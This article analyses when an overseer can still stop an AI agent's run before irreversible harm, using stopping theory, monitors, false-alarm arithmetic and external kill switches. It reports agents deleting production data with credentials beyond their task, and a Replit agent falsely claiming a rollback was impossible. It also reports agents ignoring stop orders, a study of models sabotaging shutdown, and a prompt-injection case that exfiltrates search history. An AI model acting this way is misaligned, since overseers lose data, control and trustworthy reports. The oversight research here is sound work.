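# Stopping an AI agent's plan before the point of no return

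## When a running plan can still be stopped

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, call other software over the internet or send messages. A language model receives a task and proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. This loop ends when the model marks the task as finished, when it reaches its step limit, or when somebody stops it. It is hard for an overseer to choose when to stop the agent, because stopping too often throws away good work and stopping too late may achieve nothing.

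*Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a chatbot's mistake is a misstatement that someone can correct, while the same mistake by an agent with tools can become a change that nobody can take back. An action is irreversible when the people responsible cannot restore what it changed with the means they have and the money and effort they are willing to spend. Irreversibility therefore depends on the people as much as on the action. A firm with last night's backup can restore most of a deleted customer table, but a firm without one may not be able to. Backups don't help with disclosure, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?*, since the readers of a deleted message may still know what it said.

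Irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents built on the company's Claude models. About 0.8% of them appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, so the figure is rough. Still, at that rate, a run of a hundred actions would include nearly one irreversible action on average.

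### Runs and prefixes

A trajectory is the sequence of an agent's actions and the results it observed, from the start of a task to its end. A run is one trajectory, finished or still in progress. The part that has happened so far is the prefix. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, write the prefix after *t* steps as

h_t = (x, a₁, o₁, …, a_t, o_t)

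where *x* is the task, each *a* an action and each *o* what the agent observed after it. An overseer who has to decide at step *t* has h_t and nothing later.

Sometimes no single step in the prefix looks wrong. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), which measures such runs, opens with an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database. It reads customers' emails, including personal details, and saves what it found to a working file. It then emails the team the summary and the raw records through an outside service. Reading the records was arguably necessary, saving a file is routine, and the user had asked for the email, so a check that looks at each action alone would probably approve all of them.

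A monitor, meaning a program or model that gives a score or an alarm, has to read the prefix, the part of the run completed so far, while the run is still going on. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes an agent that opens a note containing a planted request to email a week of the user's search history to an outside address. The agent treats the request as an instruction, retrieves the history and sends it. A verdict on the complete trajectory would arrive after the email had gone. Verdicts on prefixes come in time but can be unsteady. One existing monitor, AgentDoG-4B, scored this run at 1.00 on the user's opening request, 0.00 once the agent had searched the note, and 1.00 again from the retrieval onward. Someone has to decide how to act on scores that change like this.

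### The braking car

The point of no return is the last moment at which some available response still prevents the irreversible harm. A car makes the idea exact. Suppose it travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph) towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

A car that needs 25 m to stop will stop a metre short of a wall if its brakes take effect 26 m away. If they take effect at 24 m, the car hits the wall, but at only 4 m/s, so braking late is still much better than not braking. Some harms from AI agents are also a matter of degree. If an agent is sending a thousand wrong emails, a late stop can still prevent nine hundred of them. Other harms, such as publishing a password, are mostly all-or-nothing.

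If the driver instead takes one second to react, the car covers 20 m before the brakes engage, so the driver has to notice the wall from at least 45 m away. This delay alone moves the point of no return 20 m earlier.

One second is shorter than the average driver's reaction time, which the research body TRL put at 1.5 seconds. The British Highway Code figures on RAC's *stopping distances* page allow a "thinking distance" of 12 m at 40 mph and 15 m at 50 mph. According to the road-safety charity Brake, those distances assume an alert driver who reacts in 0.67 seconds. The car in the example would stop in about 38 m with a reaction time of 0.67 seconds and about 55 m with 1.5 seconds.

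Whether a plan can still be stopped also depends on which responses are considered. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of whether driving models react to an object inserted into their path, uses the same braking limit of 8 m/s². With half a second of look-ahead, braking could not prevent the collision in 22% of the cases from one data set and 28% from another; at the longer look-ahead times, it always could. But the test considers only braking along the original path, and swerving might have prevented some of those collisions. Fraichard and Asama's robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* (2004) uses a stricter definition, under which a collision is inevitable only if it eventually follows no matter what the robot does from its current state.

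For an agent, the equivalent of the driver's reaction time is the number of actions it completes while someone reads, thinks and presses stop. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and that the longest stretches of work had grown to over 45 minutes by January 2026. Someone who first checks the screen after a minute is too late to affect more than half of all stretches. Requiring approval before each action, as Claude Code does by default, removes the problem because the agent takes no further steps while the reviewer decides, even if that takes an hour. The drawbacks are that the agent sits idle during the review and the reviewer has to check every action.

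### The harmful step, the last chance and the near-certain forecast

People use "point of no return" for at least three different moments. One is the step that does the harm. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks each action before the agent executes it, and defines the "first hazard step" as the earliest step whose proposed action would trigger a concrete hazard. The last chance for such a filter to prevent the harm often comes just before the harmful step, so the distinction between these two moments may seem unimportant.

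When an action takes time to have its effects, an overseer may still be able to stop the plan after the agent has acted. Suppose an agent schedules a database to be deleted at midnight, and anyone with the right password can cancel the deletion until then. If the only person with the password goes home at six and can't be reached, the point of no return is six o'clock, hours before any harm occurs. The point of no return can also come after a step that looks irreversible. For example, if a deleted file stays in a recycle bin for thirty days, the overseer has thirty days to restore it.

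Predicting harm is different from identifying the point of no return. If a driver is asleep and the car is heading straight for a wall 200 m away, a crash is almost certain unless someone intervenes, but a passenger can easily prevent it by grabbing the wheel. If a child runs out from behind a van 15 m ahead, the point of no return has passed before anyone had reason to predict a collision. Dhodapkar and Pishori use "points of no return" to mean states from which their model puts the probability of a violation within five steps above 85%. That is a forecast about an agent left to itself, and an overseer who sees it may still have time to act.

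Shen and colleagues also use the phrase for forecasts, but theirs are about failing a task and involve no lasting damage. They took failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the state of the machine at many points along each run, and restarted the agent repeatedly from each point to count how often it still succeeded. They call the probability of success from a given point its value. Their point of no return is the earliest step from which the value stays at or below 15%, with 95% confidence at each tested point. Across 47 failed runs of their main agent, the step with the largest drop in value came at a median of 28% of the way through. It was usually an ordinary action such as reading a file, after which the agent settled on a wrong diagnosis. The point of no return came a median of six steps after that drop.

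The exact location of the largest drop is uncertain, since the method recovered it in only 28% of simulated repeats. Its early timing matters more to an overseer, because an error message or failing test may appear long after the task is lost. Even after the agent passes a point of no return, an overseer can still restart the task. Restarting with the remaining steps, when the measurements favoured it, raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57.

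### False alarms, misses and lead time

An overseer can go wrong in two directions.

| | The run would have ended well | The run was heading for irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer stops it** | False alarm: good work lost | Harm prevented, if the stop comes before the point of no return; otherwise a miss |
| **Overseer lets it continue** | Good work finished | Miss |

Lead time is the number of steps or seconds between an alarm and the harm it warns of. A correct alarm with too little lead time should be counted as a miss. Suppose a warning light comes on when a car is 40 m from a wall, which is two seconds away at its current speed. The driver needs 45 m to stop, including a one-second reaction time, so the car hits the wall even though the warning was correct.

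An alarm also helps only if a suitable response follows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) covers 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents, annotated with AI assistance. In most of them, the trajectory already contained enough evidence to stop the failure. In a third of the runs, some part of the system detected the fault, but the response never removed it.

False alarms are easy to underestimate because harmful runs are rare. Suppose ten runs in a thousand are heading for harm, and a monitor flags nine of the ten along with 5% of the good ones. It will raise about 59 alarms, 50 of them false. Actual monitors can have a much higher false alarm rate than 5%. Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful runs in among failures and asked language models to mark the first mistake. Two of the newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each found a mistake in eight of the ten successful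 runs. The models were judging completed runs and could not stop them, but a controller that restarted wherever they marked a mistake would have thrown away a lot of finished work.

These errors are hard to count because whether a stop was a false alarm depends on what the run would have done next, and stopping it prevents anyone from finding out. Researchers get around this by replaying runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm. A company whose agent writes to real customers can't do the same, because it can't reproduce how those customers would have responded.

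### States and absorbing states

A prefix can be hundreds of actions long, and hardly any two are alike. To learn from past runs, a method has to compress each prefix into a state, a short description of the situation. Three states are enough for the agent with the customer emails: *clean* (it holds no customer records), *holding* (the records are in its working file) and *leaked* (the records have gone outside). Suppose that past runs moved between these states from one step to the next with these invented probabilities:

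| From | To clean | To holding | To leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Holding** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Leaked** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These are transition probabilities, and each row sums to one. An agent that holds the records has a 30% chance of stripping them out at the next step and a 20% chance of leaking them. *Leaked* is an absorbing state, which means a run that enters it never leaves. It is also the only state in this example's unsafe set, the states in which the harm has already happened.

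The table can also be used to calculate the probability of a leak over several steps. From *holding*, the agent can leak on the first step (0.2) or stay in *holding* for one step and then leak (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), so the probability of a leak within two steps is 0.3. From *clean*, the agent has to move to *holding* before it can leak, so the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Within three steps, the probabilities rise to about 0.36 and 0.09. The probability of getting from one state to another is called reachability, and it depends heavily on the number of steps allowed. With unlimited steps, this agent is certain to leak, because the table has no other state where a run can end.

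A run may never reach the point of no return if it can first enter a second absorbing state, meaning another state it cannot leave. In the textbook chapter *Markov Chains*, Grinstead and Snell describe a drunkard who wanders at random along a street between his home and a bar and stays at whichever he reaches first. With three corners in between, he ends up in the bar with probability 1/4 if he starts at the corner next to his home and 3/4 if he starts at the corner next to the bar. In a real run, reaching home corresponds to the agent finishing the job and stopping.

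This arithmetic assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, however the run got there. That is the Markov property, and a process that has it is a Markov chain. An agent's run may not have it. An exercise in *Markov Chains* shows how the property fails. A friend picks at random between a fair coin and a coin with two heads, then keeps tossing the one she picked and reports only the results. After one reported head, the chance of another is 5/6. After two it is 9/10, although the present state is heads in both cases, because the second head is further evidence that she holds the two-headed coin. Similarly, an overseer who wonders whether a planted instruction has hijacked an agent might learn little from one odd action, but learns more from the same action after two others. Adding history to the state repairs the model, but leaves fewer past runs from which to estimate each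 probability.

At every step, the overseer chooses whether to stop the run or let it continue, based only on the prefix, which is the part of the run observed so far. Stopping gives up whatever the run would still have achieved, while waiting one more step provides another observation, but the agent may pass the point of no return during that step. A stopping rule specifies the choice in advance for every possible prefix. For a job with a single irreversible step, one can calculate the best rule exactly.

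## Three deletions by AI agents and the time there was to stop them

A calculation like that assumes that the overseer knows which step is irreversible and that the agent stops when told to. At least one of these assumptions looks doubtful in each of three deletions by AI agents between July 2025 and April 2026.

### PocketOS: a nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the run in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he published while the data was still missing.

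The agent came across a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an API token to do this, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane had not known that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups in the same volume were gone.

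The search for a token is the earliest warning sign in Crane's account. He gives no times for it, but an agent can go from such a search to sending a request in well under a minute. The last moment to prevent the deletion was just before the agent sent the request. Shutting down Cursor during the nine seconds would probably not have stopped the deletion, because Railway's computers were already carrying it out.

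Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything, and PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

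PocketOS most likely got all its data back, though accounts differ. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the data from recent months, and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss". Both match what Crane knew on the Saturday. On 27 April, however, he posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was "back up with all their data". Railway has an obvious interest in saying so, and Crane did not say in his short post how complete the recovery was.

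That was possible because Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of a disaster such as a data centre failure. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. The data therefore still existed all weekend, and its real point of no return came at least three days after the apparent one. Saturday's disruption had a much earlier point of no return. Restoring the data on Friday evening would have spared the rental firms, but only Railway could have done this. Fortune (2026) reported that another developer, Grigorev, also needed his cloud provider's support staff to get his data back. His agent had erased a production system after a setup mistake on a new laptop.

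Anyone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but deletion requests from software had no such delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those requests, saying it wanted to put the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible".

### Replit: a rollback that the agent had ruled out

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an app by giving instructions to an agent on the coding platform Replit. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) reconstructs a timeline from Lemkin's posts. According to this timeline, the agent was already adding invented people to the database on 13 July, and it overwrote the database that day without asking.

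Lemkin declared a code freeze, which meant the agent could change nothing without his permission. He warned it eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so his instruction existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the app's test and live versions shared one database. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran a command on that database and wiped the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

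LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces what Lemkin posted on 18 July. The agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which restores a saved earlier state, was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation had described rollback as covering database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent did not have access to the right internal documents. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim from an agent.

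A false report of this kind can cause the loss it describes. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers on its Core plan can now restore a live database from the last seven days of history. A customer who believed the agent for eight days would no longer be able to recover the deleted data.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and report success after destroying data. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case from the same month in which Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It then "moved" a user's files into the missing folder one by one, which destroyed them, and reported that this stage of the work was complete. Vanlightly argues that an agent with a wrong picture of the system will also be wrong about how to repair it. In both cases the person would have done better to check the database or the disk than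 to ask the agent.

Lemkin had five days between the first overwriting and the deletion, much longer than there was in the PocketOS case. He could have moved the data elsewhere or stopped using the agent, and Replit could have separated the two databases, as it did within days of his complaint. But the overwriting on 13 July didn't show which later command would cause the deletion. Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of prompts, so it's hard to tell how long someone watching the final run would have had.

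### Summer Yue's inbox: three orders to stop

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw on her Mac mini and gave it instructions by chat message. In February 2026 she asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

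Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation to fit the model's limit on text. Compaction removed her instruction to wait. An overseer with the complete log would still have seen the instruction, but the model had only the shortened version.

Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts along with a description of her screenshot, which shows the time of each message:

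- 6:00 pm: Yue asks what is going on and what the agent is doing.
- 6:01 pm: "Do not do that"
- 6:02 pm: "Stop don't do anything"
- 6:03 pm: "STOP OPENCLAW"

The agent carried on throughout. Its notes beside the commands included plans to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep, and to keep looping until the old messages were gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

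Windows Central reported that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Even if Windows Central is right, the emails may not have been lost. The agent's notes refer to trashing messages, and Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days. If the commands did what the notes describe, Yue had a month to recover each email, although she couldn't be sure of that while she was running.

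Her choice of words may also have mattered. Tom's Hardware reported that readers had told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, the software running the model would have acted on "stop" by itself, but it passed "Stop don't do anything" to the model as one more message to interpret.

| | PocketOS | Replit | Inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earliest visible warning** | Agent searches for a token outside its task | Agent overwrites the database on 13 July | Agent runs unapproved commands, around 6:00 pm |
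| **Last stop that would have prevented the deletion** | Just before the request to Railway | Just before the database command | Before each batch of emails, so every minute counted |
| **Time between them** | Not recorded, probably short | About five days | A few minutes at most |
| **Who could have acted** | Someone watching Cursor; Railway, with a delay | Lemkin; Replit, with separate databases | Yue, at the Mac mini |
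| **When recovery was still possible** | Three days later | After the agent had ruled it out | Perhaps for 30 days |

### Whether a running agent obeys an order to stop

Crane mentions a case similar to Yue's. In December 2025, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents ignore an order, which anecdotes like these don't show.

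In the first test of orders given mid-task, an agent had to check a server's health. It chose and ran commands to find the disk usage, memory, load and busiest processes, then wrote a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a halt notice to stop at once, run nothing more and report what it had done. All the commands were read-only, so an agent that carried on did no damage. In 20 runs the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server could put it. In another 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation.

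None of the 40 runs stopped. The agents ran an average of about two and a half more commands, which was most of the remaining work. No agent mentioned the notice when it was in the command output, while all 20 that received it as a message mentioned it but still finished the job. An agent's confirmation that it has read an order is therefore poor evidence that it will obey.

These agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are old models, and the result does not hold for every model. With the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same task. Munirathinam then tried six models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, on a simulated task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, so operators would have to measure the rate for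 the model they use.

Ignoring a notice in command output is not always a fault. The agent that emailed a user's search history to a stranger went wrong because it obeyed text it found in a note. Developers try to train agents not to obey such text, and an agent trained this way may well disregard a genuine halt notice in command output. That training can't explain the 20 runs in which the notice came as a message, the runs closest to Yue's situation.

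Munirathinam compares the results of the server test with a 2025 study by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned agents partway through a job that their environment was about to shut down. Several models sabotaged the shutdown to finish the job, in up to 97% of runs, even with an explicit instruction to allow it. The agents in the server test only kept working, which is less alarming but just as much of a problem for someone trying to save a database.

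### Putting the stop mechanism outside the agent

The alternative is to stop the agent without relying on it to comply. Munirathinam added a small program to the loop that passes results back to the model. The program checked every result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found one, so the model never got another turn. This stopped all 120 runs across the same six models. As Munirathinam acknowledges, the perfect score follows from the design. It mainly confirms that the program worked. When stopping was left to the models, they took 195 further actions after the notice.

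The program did not stop any of the 60 runs without a notice, but those runs contained only ordinary output. An attacker who can write text the agent will read could copy the notice and halt good work at will, so a real system would need a way to check who sent the notice.

The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on in 2026, favours stop mechanisms of this kind. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include interruptibility among ten principles in the companion report on agents. They define it as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. They recommend that developers build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system, and give operators milder options than ending the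 run, such as slowing the agent down, pausing it or cutting it off from sensitive resources.

The report cites a case study of OpenClaw by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, which recommends running kill switches on separate infrastructure that the agent cannot alter. Yue, one of the report's contributors, did have a way to stop the agent that didn't depend on its reasoning, since killing the processes worked at once. But she could only do that at the Mac mini. She could reach the chat on her phone immediately, but her messages there went through the model.

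An external switch would have helped PocketOS less. Munirathinam's program intervenes between actions, and a single action destroyed the database. To stop that deletion, someone would have needed to hold the request before it reached Railway, or Railway would have needed to delay it. Bengio and colleagues hold whoever controls the execution environment responsible for both halting an agent and reversing its effects. They say this may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. Here it was both, because PocketOS could shut down the agent and Railway held the only recent copies of the data.

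### The runs that nobody reports

If somebody at PocketOS had noticed the agent searching for a token and closed Cursor, Crane would have had no reason to write about it. Incident collections consist almost entirely of runs that nobody stopped in time. They are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, but not of how often overseers catch it or how much warning overseers usually have when they do.

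These cases also don't show how often a warning sign would be a false alarm. Coding agents often have legitimate reasons to look through configuration files, so the search for a token is a less obvious moment to intervene than it looks in hindsight. To judge it as a warning sign, one would need to know how many harmless runs also contain it, and people don't post about those either.

The published details are uneven, and only Yue's screenshot gives times to the minute. The agents wrote their explanations afterwards in answer to an angry question, and these may not describe what caused their actions. One example is the PocketOS agent's statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. First reports also tend to go uncorrected. The OECD's summary still lists a significant loss of data, although Crane announced the recovery three days after the deletion.

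## A job with one irreversible step: the stopping rule worked out

Suppose, unlike in those three cases, that the overseer knows which step is irreversible and that the agent always obeys an order to stop. An agent prepares a company's monthly payments to suppliers. Its last action sends them to the bank, and after that nobody can get the money back. Before then, a monitor checks the run five times, once after each stage of the work, and each check either gives a warning or comes back clear. All the numbers are invented:

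- One run in 100 is bad, meaning that it went wrong at the start and will pay the wrong people. The rest are good.
- Each check gives a warning with probability 0.5 in a bad run and 0.1 in a good one, whatever the other checks showed.
- Stopping a good run costs 1, and letting a bad run send its payments costs 50. Stopping a bad run costs nothing, and neither does letting a good one finish.

Let *p* be the probability that the run is bad, given the prefix so far. After the last check, stopping has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, since it costs 1 only if the run is good. Letting the run go on has an expected cost of 50*p*. Stopping is cheaper when

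50p > 1 − p, or p / (1 − p) > 1/50

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds that the run is bad, so the overseer should stop the run when the odds exceed 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%. Before any check the odds are 1 to 99. An overseer without a monitor should therefore let every run continue.

Each check changes the odds. A warning is five times as likely in a bad run as in a good one, so it multiplies the odds by 5. A clear check multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. After two warnings and three clear checks, in any order, the odds are

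1/99 × 5² × (5/9)³ ≈ 1/23

which is above 1/50. After one warning and four clear checks they are about 1/208, well below it. The best rule is to stop at two or more warnings.

| Rule | Good runs stopped (false alarms) | Bad runs let through (misses) | Expected cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop every run** | 100% | 0% | 0.99 |
| **Never stop** | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |
| **Decide after one check** | 10% | 50% | 0.349 |
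| **Five checks, stop at one warning** | 41% | 3.1% | 0.421 |
| **Five checks, stop at two warnings** | 8.1% | 18.75% | 0.174 |
| **Five checks, stop at three warnings** | 0.9% | 50% | 0.258 |

The best rule has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.081 for false alarms plus 0.01 × 0.1875 × 50 for misses. Out of a thousand runs, it stops about 81 good ones and eight of the ten bad ones, so nine in ten of its alarms are false. An overseer who stops the run at any single warning does worse with five checks than with one, because four in ten good runs produce at least one warning by chance.

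### Working backwards from the last check

The threshold of 1/50 applies when no more checks are coming. Earlier in the run, the overseer can also wait for the next one. The optimal stopping recursion covers both situations:

V(h_t) = min{ S(h_t), E[V(h_{t+1})] }

V(h_t) is the value of the prefix, here the lowest expected cost the overseer can still achieve from it. S(h_t) is the expected cost of stopping now, which is 1 − *p*. The last term is the expected cost after one more check, averaged over its possible results. After the fifth check the only alternative to stopping is to let the payments go through, so V(h_5) is the smaller of 1 − *p* and 50*p*. Every earlier value depends on later ones, so the calculation works backwards from the end. If the overseer had other options, such as asking the agent to redo a stage, the minimum would include their expected costs too.

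In a run with one warning in its first four checks, *p* is 0.86%. Stopping now has an expected loss of 0.99, and deciding now to let the payments go has an expected loss of 0.43. If the overseer waits for the fifth check and stops only on another warning, false alarms add 0.99 × 0.1 and misses add 0.0086 × 0.5 × 50, for a total of about 0.31. The fifth check therefore lowers the expected loss by about 0.12.

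The fifth check has value only if exactly one of the first four gave a warning. If all four were clear, a warning would bring the total to one, which is too few to justify stopping. If two or more gave warnings, a clear result would still leave the odds above 1/50, so the overseer can stop as soon as the second warning arrives. If the fifth check cost 0.1, it would be worth running after exactly one warning, but running it every time would not be worthwhile, because only 29% of runs reach that point.

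Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, use the same kind of recursion for agents that rely on stored information that may be out of date, such as a customer's address. They warn against scoring a check by how much it reduces the expected loss from going ahead, because on average no check reduces that loss. In the payments example, the first check raises *p* from 1% to 4.8% if it gives a warning and lowers it to 0.56% if it doesn't, but the average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is still 1%. A check is useful only if some result would lead the overseer to act differently.

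Looking only one check ahead can also mislead. After three clear checks, neither of the next two could change the decision alone, but two warnings together would. Wang and colleagues handle such pairs by looking two checks ahead when a single check seems worthless. On the ToolSandbox benchmark, this shortcut scored the same as solving the full recursion with the same inputs. That suggests an overseer should worry less about the calculation than about the probabilities and costs that go into it.

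The recursion also implies that an overseer should wait even if the first check gives a warning, which may seem reckless. The warning raises the odds to about 1 in 20, far above 1/50, so an overseer who had to decide immediately would stop, with an expected loss of 0.95. Waiting for the other four checks and stopping if any of them gives a warning lowers the expected loss to 0.48. The payments are still in the company's account, so the overseer loses nothing by waiting.

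Without any checks, the lowest expected cost is 0.5. It falls to 0.349 with one check, 0.313 with two, 0.278 with three, 0.208 with four and 0.174 with five. The information from all five checks is therefore worth 0.326, but only if their results arrive before the payments go out.

### When harm can come at any step

Now suppose that a bad run may also send its payments early. Between each check and the next, a bad run that has not yet done its harm does it with probability 0.2. Waiting now has a price, which the recursion adds to the cost of continuing:

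cost of waiting = 0.2 × p × 50 + expected cost of what follows

In the run whose first check gave a warning, *p* is 4.8%. The expected loss from stopping is still 0.95. The expected loss from waiting is 1.16, made up of 0.48 for the harm that may come before the second check and 0.68 for what follows, so the overseer should stop at once. With four checks still to come, the probability at which stopping becomes the best choice falls from about 17% to 3.7%.

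An overseer who kept to the old rule of two warnings would lose an average of 0.327 per run, against 0.302 under the best rule. Most of the difference arises because an overseer following the best rule stops the run if the first check gives a warning, without waiting for a second. But that overseer lets the run continue if the second warning arrives only at the fifth check. By then, a bad run has a 59% chance of having done its harm, and the harm that stopping might still prevent no longer justifies the risk of stopping a good run.

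### From ammunition tests to change detection

Statisticians first worked on this problem for weapons testing. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain complained that firing a fixed number of test rounds was wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, couldn't solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald proposed first setting the acceptable risk of each kind of mistake, then collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose.

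Wald's test multiplies likelihood ratios, just as the overseer multiplies by 5 or 5/9, and stops when the product passes an upper or a lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. E-valuator, an alarm for AI agents, builds on Wald's idea.

An inspector in doubt can always fire another round, but the overseer of the payments run has only five checks before the deadline. With five checks of this quality, no rule can keep both the false alarm rate and the miss rate below 15%.

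Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick's *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949) covers the general case, in which someone can either stop and choose among several actions or pay for more information. According to QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, they solved such problems by working backwards from the end, before Richard Bellman developed the method as dynamic programming in the 1950s.

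Wald's test assumes that the batch is good or bad throughout. An agent's run may start well and go wrong halfway, for example when the agent reads a planted instruction. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, looked for the rule that detects such a change with the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, write the quantity to minimise as

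P(alarm before the change) + λ × E[delay after the change]

where λ is the cost of one step of delay relative to a false alarm. If a good run goes bad at each step with the same probability ρ, the probability that it is bad rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)ρ before each check. Bayes' rule then adjusts it for the result. Shiryaev proved that the best rule raises the alarm when this probability reaches a fixed threshold. The threshold can stay fixed because there is no last step, so the future looks the same from every point with the same *p*.

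The small term with ρ matters a lot over a long run. If ρ is 0.002 and the checks are those of the payments example, no number of clear checks brings the probability below about 0.25%. A single warning then raises it to 2.2%. In the original example, where runs are good or bad from the start, a hundred clear checks would make a later warning almost meaningless.

Shiryaev's formula gives every step of delay the same penalty. That suits an agent that keeps sending wrong emails, but not the payments run, where delay does no harm until the last step. Halme and Koivunen also describe a version by Poor in which the penalty for delay grows exponentially, as it might when one failure in a power grid sets off others. The best alarm for that case adds a constant to its running score at every step, so it moves closer to going off even when the evidence stays the same.

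### The value of keeping the choice open

Environmental economists reached the same result from a different problem. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest form of the model. A planner can develop a piece of land now, develop it in a second period, or preserve it throughout. Land developed now stays developed. At the start of the second period, the planner learns θ, which determines how much development and preservation are worth.

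Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. The two choices in the first period are worth

Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Preserve now: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The maximum is inside the expectation because the planner will choose after learning θ. A planner who ignores this would pick the higher of the two averages, which gives B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. That figure is never higher than the correct one. The difference between them is the option value, which many economists call quasi-option value to distinguish it from another concept with the same name.

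The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest. Preserving it in both periods is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be ecologically valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a decision today to preserve the forest for good is worth 190 on average. Preserving it now and deciding later is worth 230, because the planner can keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one. The option value is the difference, 40. The planner should therefore refuse an offer of 210 to clear the forest now, even though it exceeds 190.

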